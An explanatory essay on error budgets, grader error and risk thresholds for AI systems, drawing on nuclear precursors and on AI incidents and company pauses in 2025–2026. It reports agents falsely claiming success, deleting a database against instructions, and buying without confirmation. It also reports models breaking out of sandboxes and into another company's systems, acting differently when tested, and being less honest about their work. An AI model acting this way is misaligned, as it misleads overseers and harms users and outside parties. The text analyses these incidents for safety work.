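The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it is at least 1 in 1,000. Adding the probabilities gives a rough measure of how close an industry has come to an accident. If 94 reactors had one event at 1 in 1,000 and nine at 1 in 100,000 in a year, the total would be 0.00109, or about 1 in 86,000 per reactor. If we knew only that none of the 94 had melted down, the risk could still be as high as 3% per reactor, by the rule of three.

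The calculation uses the same kind of models as the original risk assessment, so it can contain the same errors. But it replaces part of the forecast with what actually happened, and can reveal that plants get into dangerous conditions more often than their owners predicted. It can also account for damage that nobody had noticed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a lining about one centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water. The reactor had been producing electricity as usual, but the NRC later estimated that the plant's defects had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over a year.

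An incident at the same plant 25 years earlier had been an even more useful warning. In September 1977, a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had built the reactor warned his colleagues in writing that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake, but the company did not send its customers new instructions. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company, and operators again cut back the cooling water. That reactor had been running at nearly full power, and about half of its core melted.

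## Error budgets for the everyday failures of AI systems

Most failures of AI systems are minor, like a failed web search. A chatbot goes offline, gives a wrong answer or refuses a harmless request, and the user tries again or looks elsewhere. An agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) puts a file in the wrong folder, and someone moves it back. These failures are frequent and mostly repairable, so an error budget suits them in principle, but they are difficult to count.

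### How many nines AI services have

Downtime is the easiest failure to count, and the big AI companies report it on public status pages. The table uses figures from Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude and the programming agent Claude Code, and OpenAI (2026), which makes ChatGPT. Both companies also sell access to their models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the models.

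| Service | Period | Uptime | Nines | Downtime per 30 days at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude website | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 2.2 | 4.6 hours |
| Claude Code | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.38% | 2.2 | 4.5 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 2.3 | 3.9 hours |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 3.0 | 39 minutes |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 4.0 | 4 minutes |

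Claude's uptime had been lower earlier in the year. Anthropic reported 98.82% uptime for the website over the 90 days to 10 June, which is less than two nines (99%).

The two companies' figures aren't really comparable. They cover different months, and OpenAI averages over all its models, types of customer and types of error. A customer who depends on one model could lose a day's work while the average barely changed.

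More recent incidents show how quickly a service could use up a strict error budget. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic reported about two hours of login problems, followed by two and a half hours of poor performance across several services. Three days later, another incident lasted 73 minutes. A total outage lasting 73 minutes would exceed a month's error budget at 99.9%, though some requests probably still succeeded during these incidents.

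The usual methods should work for these failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of serious incidents in a very large LLM service, found that operational measures or automatic recovery resolved most of them without a code change.

### Why quality is harder to budget

An uptime figure counts any answer that arrives as a success, even a wrong one. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, but nothing in the system compared the chatbot's claim with the real policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

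Bajaj, an independent researcher, classified 36 verifiable public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Incidents that reach courts and newspapers aren't a fair sample, and nobody can include those still undiscovered.

A team also has to decide what to count. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a reliability figure needs a specified group of users, a definition of failure and a unit, such as a task or a conversation. The choice of unit changes the failure rate. If each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, about 2% of 20-answer conversations will contain a failure.

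Unnecessary refusals need their own indicator. Otherwise a team could reduce its count of harmful answers by making the model refuse any doubtful request, and the monitoring would record each refusal as a success.

### What a grader's mistakes do to the budget

People can't read millions of conversations, so companies often use a second language model to grade the answers. The grader makes mistakes too, and when failures are rare, its mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

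Suppose 0.1% of answers are failures. The grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of good answers. In a million answers:

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,000 | 900 |
| Good answers | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

When a service exactly meets a 99.9% objective, the grader reports a failure rate of about 1.1%, so the service appears to have spent its error budget almost 11 times over. About nine in ten of the grader's flags are false. If the true failure rate then doubled, the reported rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%, which a team could easily dismiss as noise.

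*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of answers, estimating the grader's error rates from it, and working backward:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which matches the true rate. But the team has to know the false-flag rate very precisely. If the grader flags 1.1% of good answers and the team believes it flags 1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If the grader flags 0.9%, the corrected rate is below zero. To know the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, at 95% confidence, people would have to label about 38,000 good answers.

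The team might have to repeat this work after each release. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one model's correction for another assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both.

Using the grader as a filter is more practical. If people check a random 1,000 of the 10,890 flags, they will find about 83 real failures, which suggests the grader caught about 900 in total. To estimate how many it missed, the team can plant known failures among the answers and see how many the grader flags.

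A grader can also miss nearly every failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automatic pass/fail check flagged no failures in 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. An error budget based on the check would have been unspent. No correction can help when the reported rate is zero, because a perfect agent and a check that detects nothing would produce the same result.

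The grader had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, and 114 of them concerned the customer's basket or the step that confirms an order. But it could score only the customer's intent, personalisation and "brand voice", so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use those scores and covered only crashes and a few fixed errors. Zhang and colleagues work for Lumivate, the company behind the study, and describe a single product, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, though the mistake would be easy to repeat.

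### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had tested the update on sets of questions about maths, coding and general chat, run safety tests, and asked experts to talk to the model. It had also tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage. The scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to approve launches measured flattery. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

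Users' approval was a particularly bad indicator for this update because OpenAI had also used it in training. One of the changes rewarded the model for the kind of answers that earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. An error budget that counted each thumbs-down as a failure might have recorded fewer failures as the flattery got worse.

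OpenAI watched the update for two days and by Sunday 27 April knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback restored the old model for them. Although a rollback can be easy for a company, it can't undo the effects of advice that users have already followed.

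OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good. Error budgets were meant to replace arguments about whether a release felt safe, but in this case the feeling was more accurate than the measurements.

### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults:

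| Fault | Start | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
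| New code exposed a bug in another program | 25 August | The model sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Rollback on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements, and tried them on small groups first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. The complaints were a better signal, but at first they looked like ordinary variation in user feedback. Anthropic began to investigate only in late August.

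If Anthropic had counted each misrouted request as a failure against a 99.9% objective, the burn rate on 5 August would have been 8, fast enough to use up a 30-day budget in less than four days. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it would have been 160, fast enough to use up the budget in four and a half hours. An error budget would therefore have given an early warning, but only if someone had already thought to measure misrouting. The misrouted requests still returned answers, so a plain success rate would have counted them as successes.

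The share of requests also understates how many people had a problem. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one misrouted message. Because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, some people got bad answers repeatedly. A measure based on each user's experience, like the one Google's engineers built for Gmail, would have shown this better.

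Rollback was most useful where engineers could link the symptoms to a particular change. They never reproduced the third fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. Anthropic listed the episode on its status page as an incident titled *Model output quality* (2025), and said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems.

### Separate budgets for serious failures

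Both cases involved faults that affected many people, but rarer failures can do more harm while barely changing the overall failure rate. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and each week it seriously fails one user in a million, for example by encouraging someone in a crisis to harm themselves. That is 1,200 serious failures a week, or more than 62,000 a year. If each user sends 20 messages a week, a 99.9% objective allows 24 million failed answers a week. The 1,200 serious failures would use 0.005% of that budget.

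A trial before release would probably not reveal the problem either. If 100,000 people used the new version for a week, the chance of even one such failure would be about 10%.

Giving serious failures more weight in a shared error budget still lets a team offset them with minor fixes. If one serious failure counts as much as 1,000 wrong answers, a team can make up for it by fixing 1,000 wrong answers about film trivia. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 12 measures, left safety out of its overall score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have a good average. The paper treats a decline in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which no improvement elsewhere can offset.

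Bajaj proposes different acceptable failure rates for critical decisions, customer service, internal work and experiments. This is a sensible start, since a wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than a clumsy draft of an email. But one use can produce both trivial and serious failures, so a team needs to classify the failures as well as the uses.

### Mistakes that an agent can't undo

An agent's mistakes need separate classes because they change something outside the conversation. A user can ignore a bad answer, but an agent may have acted before anyone reads its report. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

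*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. The lowest covers actions that only read information. The next covers actions whose effects can be undone exactly, and the one above it covers those whose effects can be compensated for, leaving a small, acceptable difference. The highest includes disclosing information to outsiders, because deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. The software also puts any action it doesn't recognise in the highest class.

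A mistake counts here as exactly reversible only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Fewer mistakes meet this standard than it seems. In one test, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original perfectly but also erased a colleague's later edits.

A company could use these distinctions to decide how to limit each kind of failure:

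| Failure | Can someone undo it? | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| The service doesn't respond | The user can retry | Ordinary error budget |
| Wrong answer or needless refusal | Usually, if the user notices | Separate budgets, measured on samples that people check |
| An agent damages a file that has a backup | Yes, if nobody has changed the file since | Smaller budget, with regular tests of the backup |
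| An agent makes a wrong payment | Perhaps, if the recipient agrees to a refund | Spending cap, approval for large sums and a review of every error |
| An agent deletes the only copy or leaks private data | No | No budget, and a design that prevents the action |

The same action can fall into different classes depending on the system. A deletion is a minor fault if the system keeps deleted files for 30 days and a permanent loss if it doesn't. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the related point that better tools can make an action easier to undo, for example by adding a way to cancel an order, but a better model can't.

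Waghmare and Sufi tested their scheme on recordings of agents at work. In 29 of them, an attacker had tricked the agent into a harmful action that the researchers could identify. Their rules would have required a person's approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Their rules caught the 11 extra cases because they treat visits to web pages as possible leaks. The classification is less settled, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with only about half and thought most of the others were too low.

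Approval also takes people's time. In 1,209 harmless recordings, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per task. A company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a day would have to answer nearly 16,000 requests, which would take about 130 hours a day at 30 seconds each. People who approve requests all day are also likely to stop reading them. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) therefore suggests limiting an agent's autonomy by budgets for money, risk and human attention at once.

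### Objectives for agents

The most thoroughly tested proposal is in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026), which specifies in advance what should be true when an agent has finished, and by when. A separate program, rather than a language model, then checks whether that condition is met. The agent can't write the condition, see the checks or declare the task complete.

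They tried this on a working data storage service with seven models. In one task, the agent had to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds and confirm that it had arrived. Without the separate check deciding the outcome, the agents met the condition in 33 of 56 trials and missed it in 23. The researchers compared several ways of judging success:

| Method | Accepted, of 23 failures | Not accepted, of 33 successes |
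|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 |
| No error messages or alarms | 14 | 1 |
| A language model that reads the agent's record | 0 | 20 |
| One look at the storage when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

In six of the 21 false reports, the agent checked the destination, found nothing there, and still reported success. A single check of the storage worked well for copying but poorly for deletion, where it missed 9 of 16 failures because changes take time to reach every site.

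The researchers then let the program decide when a task was complete and, if necessary, make the agent try again. Across 112 copying trials, half of them with an artificial delay, it accepted 109 as complete, and later checks contradicted none of them. It reported the other three as unverified. For the two models with itemised bills, the extra work raised model costs by 5–17%. In the delayed trials, every first attempt still missed the deadline, and those misses stayed on the record even when a later attempt succeeded.

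This provides a trustworthy count of failures, which is what an error budget needs most. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest using their results in error budgets but haven't tried it. Their method also works only if someone can state the desired result precisely, so no similar program can check whether a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce. Even for the copied file, it compared only the size, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed.

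In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose an error budget for the quality of agents' decisions. Agents would get more autonomy while much of the budget remained and less as it ran down. The three studies in the paper cover past failures, existing tools and companies' current practices, so none tests whether the budget works.

Such a rule could be dangerous if it were applied to all of an agent's actions together. An agent that had filed 10,000 documents correctly would have plenty of budget left, and the company might then let it make payments, even though its filing record is almost no evidence of how well it would handle them. A safer version would keep a separate record for each class of action and extend the agent's autonomy only within that class. Actions that nobody can undo would still need approval, however good the agent's record.

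## Error budgets and decisions to deploy AI systems that could do irreversible harm

A company can make an agent ask for approval before it deletes a file, but nobody can approve in advance everything a highly capable model might do. For the gravest harms, the company has to decide whether to deploy the model at all. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) expect much of the danger from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, to come from a small number of such decisions. An error budget needs frequent, countable failures, but a company may make only a few of these decisions a year and may not get another chance after a bad one.

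### Training, internal use and release

A developer first decides whether to start a large training run, then whether its own staff may use the model for practical work, and finally whether to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these three stages and says a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

A developer can delete a worrying model before releasing it, and can withdraw a released model that runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people have copies that nobody can recall.

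Koessler and colleagues name three main fears: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons in the hands of terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. The first two mostly involve people misusing a model, so they depend heavily on release. The third could happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. This harmed outsiders even though nobody had decided to release anything, so a limit on releases alone would not have covered it.

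### Whether small failures come first

OpenAI has long argued for what it calls iterative deployment. It releases gradually more capable models, watches how people use and misuse each one, and applies the lessons to the next. The reasoning resembles the case for a staged rollout.

Even people who accept this reasoning disagree about how much evidence of danger should stop a release. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of "rewriting history" about its 2019 launch of GPT-2. He thought a new OpenAI post on safety moved the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

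Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject the reasoning itself in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail then, nobody will be able to correct them.

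The disagreement depends on whether a dangerous system would fail in the same ways as its weaker predecessors, and whether people would notice. The events of 2026 give both sides some support. The July incident did limited damage, and OpenAI says it learned not to rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a test the company later built from the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

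However, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best did what people intended, and within a month rejected the next version because it was less aligned. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track this. All the evidence so far comes from systems that people could still switch off, so we can infer little from it about a system they couldn't.

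OpenAI's leaders have since moved some way toward the pessimists. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want adjustable limits on capability, while Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build such a system.

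### Limits on risk, capability and computing power

If developers can't wait for a failure, they need a limit on its probability. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold and distinguish it from two substitutes that are easier to measure:

| Threshold | Example | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training took more than 10^25 calculations, the line in the EU's AI Act | First filter, to find models that need closer scrutiny |
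| Capability | The model can attack well-protected systems without human help | Main trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk | The model raises the probability of a certain harm by more than a stated amount | Basis for choosing the capability thresholds |

They give five reasons for setting risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns harm to society directly, while a capability may turn out to be harmless. It lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety money consistently. It ties estimates to decisions, so people can't produce an estimate and then ignore it. It settles how much risk is acceptable before anyone has a launch to defend. And it leaves engineers free to find better safeguards, since it doesn't prescribe any.

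They also give four reasons against. The risk from AI is extremely hard to estimate. AI has so many uses, good and bad, that a single limit fits it poorly. Companies would have an incentive to estimate the risk too low on purpose. And someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and what to do about uncertainty.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should mostly use risk thresholds indirectly. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then map the ways a model could lead to the harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. It would base its day-to-day decisions on those capabilities. It would also consider the risk threshold when making a decision, but would not rely on it alone, at least until risk estimates improve.

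Suppose 50 criminal groups a year try to black out a city, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 0.5%. A new model would double each group's chance, which would add another 0.5 percentage points. If the limit allows an increase of 0.1 points, the developer can release the model only with safeguards that keep its help from 40 of the 50 groups:

10 groups × 1/10,000 = 0.1%

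The company can now test how much the model helps an attacker and how often its safeguards stop one. But if there are really 500 such groups, the same safeguards would let the risk rise by about one percentage point, ten times the limit. Nobody knows how many groups there are, and the company can't find out by testing the model.

Companies' published policies use capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, has a level called Critical for cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level but that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It published many test results, including that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited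 cyber requests in a set of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI did not estimate the remaining probability of severe harm.

### What European rules require

Since at least 2023, governments have asked AI companies to set limits in advance. That year, the UK government advised them to specify risk thresholds and be ready to pause if they lacked the agreed safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable, although they could define it by a model's capabilities instead of the probability of harm.

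The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires companies that sign it to explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to go ahead only if they judge that it is. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) follows this pattern and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer assesses each risk and then the overall risk, which guards against approving several dangers separately without adding them up. A later version of the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) adds safety margins that depend on how uncertain the estimates are.

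The code doesn't set an acceptable probability of harm, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both comply. It also has less influence before a model is released. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law. The framework applies OpenAI's risk assessments to released models, but to internal use only in some cases.

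### The charge of unwarranted confidence

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI, speaking for themselves, examined the safety policies of five AI companies. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found that none of the companies stated how much risk it considered acceptable or had a plan for estimating the total risk.

Collman and colleagues object most to how the companies look for danger. Each company lists the disasters it can foresee, chooses warning signs for them, and tests for those signs. If it finds none, either there were none or its tests missed them. Collman and colleagues want each company to estimate four further probabilities: that it overlooked a dangerous capability, that its tests failed to detect one, that its safeguards will prove inadequate, and that harm will occur despite them. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, because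 users may later get more out of it and a capable model may hide what it can do.

The first two of these can matter more than anything the developer measures. Suppose a developer is sure that, with its safeguards, the dangers it has listed carry only a 0.01% risk of disaster, but there is a 5% chance that it has overlooked a danger that would cause a disaster one time in ten. That possibility adds a risk of 0.5%, which is 50 times the risk from the listed dangers.

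The companies could reply that such figures are guesses. Collman and colleagues accept this but want the guesses published so that others can criticise them. They suspect that companies avoid numbers because an honest total would scare off investors and alarm politicians. They also think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's knowledge, though many developers disagree. Their request makes sense even to people who doubt them, because a company that considers the risk tiny should be willing to publish its estimate.

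Omitting a failure probability isn't always negligent. Aviation regulators left it out for software because no method could produce a trustworthy one. But aviation software companies had an outside regulator and a set of objectives that engineers could check. Most AI developers that decline to give a failure probability have neither.

### Who should choose the tolerance

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to who decides whether a risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should calculate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs, and that they use talk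 of an arms race and human extinction to justify weaker standards than those for other dangerous technologies.

Although Khlaaf and Myers West regard fears of extinction as speculative and Collman and colleagues consider extinction likely, both groups object to a developer that keeps its estimate vague and approves the result itself. Their criticisms call for different remedies. Publishing a number would address much of MIRI's complaint, but the developer would still set the tolerance.

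Other industries mostly divide the work as Starr recommended. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies usually define the acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet it, subject to inspection. AI relies mainly on companies' own promises. But Behrens and Özcan note that governments have often set limits late. The United States passed its first safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed. Waiting for a disaster before setting limits would be a poor plan when the harm is irreversible.

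A developer has to decide what to do in the meantime, and releasing a model implies some tolerance for failure. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies start experimenting with risk thresholds while regulators, who have a better claim to set them, prepare to take over that role.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. These pauses look like release freezes. Thurgood's policy for an online game specifies what starts a freeze, what ends it and who decides, and the same questions apply to the AI companies' pauses.

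| Pause | Had the developer set the trigger in advance? | Had it set the condition for resuming? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra and pauses some training, August | Yes for Astra's abilities, apparently not for the incident | Only in general terms |
| Anthropic pauses some tests and training, summer | Apparently not | Apparently not |
| OpenAI pauses its frontier training, 20 September to 1 October | Apparently not for a pause this broad | Only in general terms |
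| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It had tests, but no known pass mark | No, it dropped this version |
| Anthropic delays training of new models, reported in December | Apparently not | Only a length of six weeks is known |

In every case, the developer itself made the decision.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Of all the pauses, this one came closest to a risk budget, because the trigger was what the model might be able to do rather than harm it had done. OpenAI acted on a suspicion and didn't confirm until 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

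OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a second pause. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". It cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as its two reasons.

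OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing safety and security requirements that it had drawn up during the pause. The requirements may have been good, but outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against. Altman had explained the slowdown by saying that OpenAI always promised to act "if we felt" that models were getting ahead of safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The GPT-4o update showed that a feeling can be a sound reason to stop, but it is a weak guide to when it is safe to start again.

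At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that it did so because models were approaching or reaching the thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. When a software team changes its objective during a freeze, people may suspect that it did so in order to launch. The changes OpenAI has announced so far make the framework stricter and extend its safeguards to training, but they would be easier to trust if the old thresholds still applied to models that had already reached them.

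In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It seems to have decided case by case, because its earlier statement contained no hint of a rule requiring these steps.

OpenAI's next pause began in September, only 23 days after the large run restarted. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's August measures had included better isolation from the internet, so the first pause had addressed the right weakness without removing it. By then OpenAI also expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false. The September pause went well beyond that rule,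 because it stopped all frontier training.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1 October. The public didn't know that the pause had ended until OpenAI announced it on 23 October, three weeks later.

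Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that it was safe to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

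The decision on **GPT-6.1 Astra** was the only one of these that stopped a particular release for good. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking for permission and sometimes used outside services when this might be unsafe.

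Altman described the decision to hold back the model as part of the normal course of business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. In November, OpenAI listed it among the models it had held back to meet its safety standards. Both explanations can be true, but they imply different policies. A company that asked only whether a model was good for its users might release one that helped them but put other people at risk. OpenAI could show which standard applied by publishing a rule, for example that no new model may score worse than the last one on honesty or on asking for permission. But such a rule would still allow a series of equally unsafe models.

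Shelving the model didn't remove all the risk, because OpenAI had already trained and tested it and hopes to use the same base model for later versions. In a risk budget, the company could recover the share it had set aside for the release but not the share it had used in training.

OpenAI said on 18 November that it now required a safety review at each stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. An internal advisory group "may" review them, which leaves it unclear which ones the group has to see. Since October, OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who do this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts this as the third safety team that OpenAI has broken up.

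Anthropic's six-week delay differs from the others because it was a choice about pace, more like a quiet period in a release calendar than a freeze. The company put off pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. Such a delay gives safety researchers time to catch up, but unless someone has decided what they should achieve in six weeks, it will end whether or not they have caught up.

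### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Conditions for stopping used to be common in AI developers' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it examined said developers would halt if their safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic made one of the clearest commitments in the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promised to pause development of any model that required stronger safeguards than it could put in place.

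Collman and colleagues had already noticed that an earlier version also promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and that Anthropic removed that commitment. A pause is much harder to carry out if the company hasn't budgeted for it, just as a software team can't keep to a freeze if it has promised customers a feature for the same week.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge itself. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may get the same dangerous model from people who take fewer precautions. But every developer can make this argument, and none will stop if they all act on it.

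This is less of a problem for Google's error budgets because developers and operators work for the same company, and an executive can enforce the agreement on both. A freeze holds back some of the company's features, but its rivals' releases don't make its own users less safe. No executive has authority over all AI companies. InfoCom reports that OpenAI presented its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

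### Safety cases before training

An error budget allows releases until failures exceed a set limit, whereas a safety case requirement blocks them until someone has justified going ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British nuclear operators must write them. The proposal to use them for advanced AI dates back at least to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

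In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Under its guidelines, developers should provide evidence about the model's behaviour, the strength of its containment and the quality of monitoring. Colleagues should write down their objections beforehand, as if explaining a failure that had already happened. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then have to approve the run.

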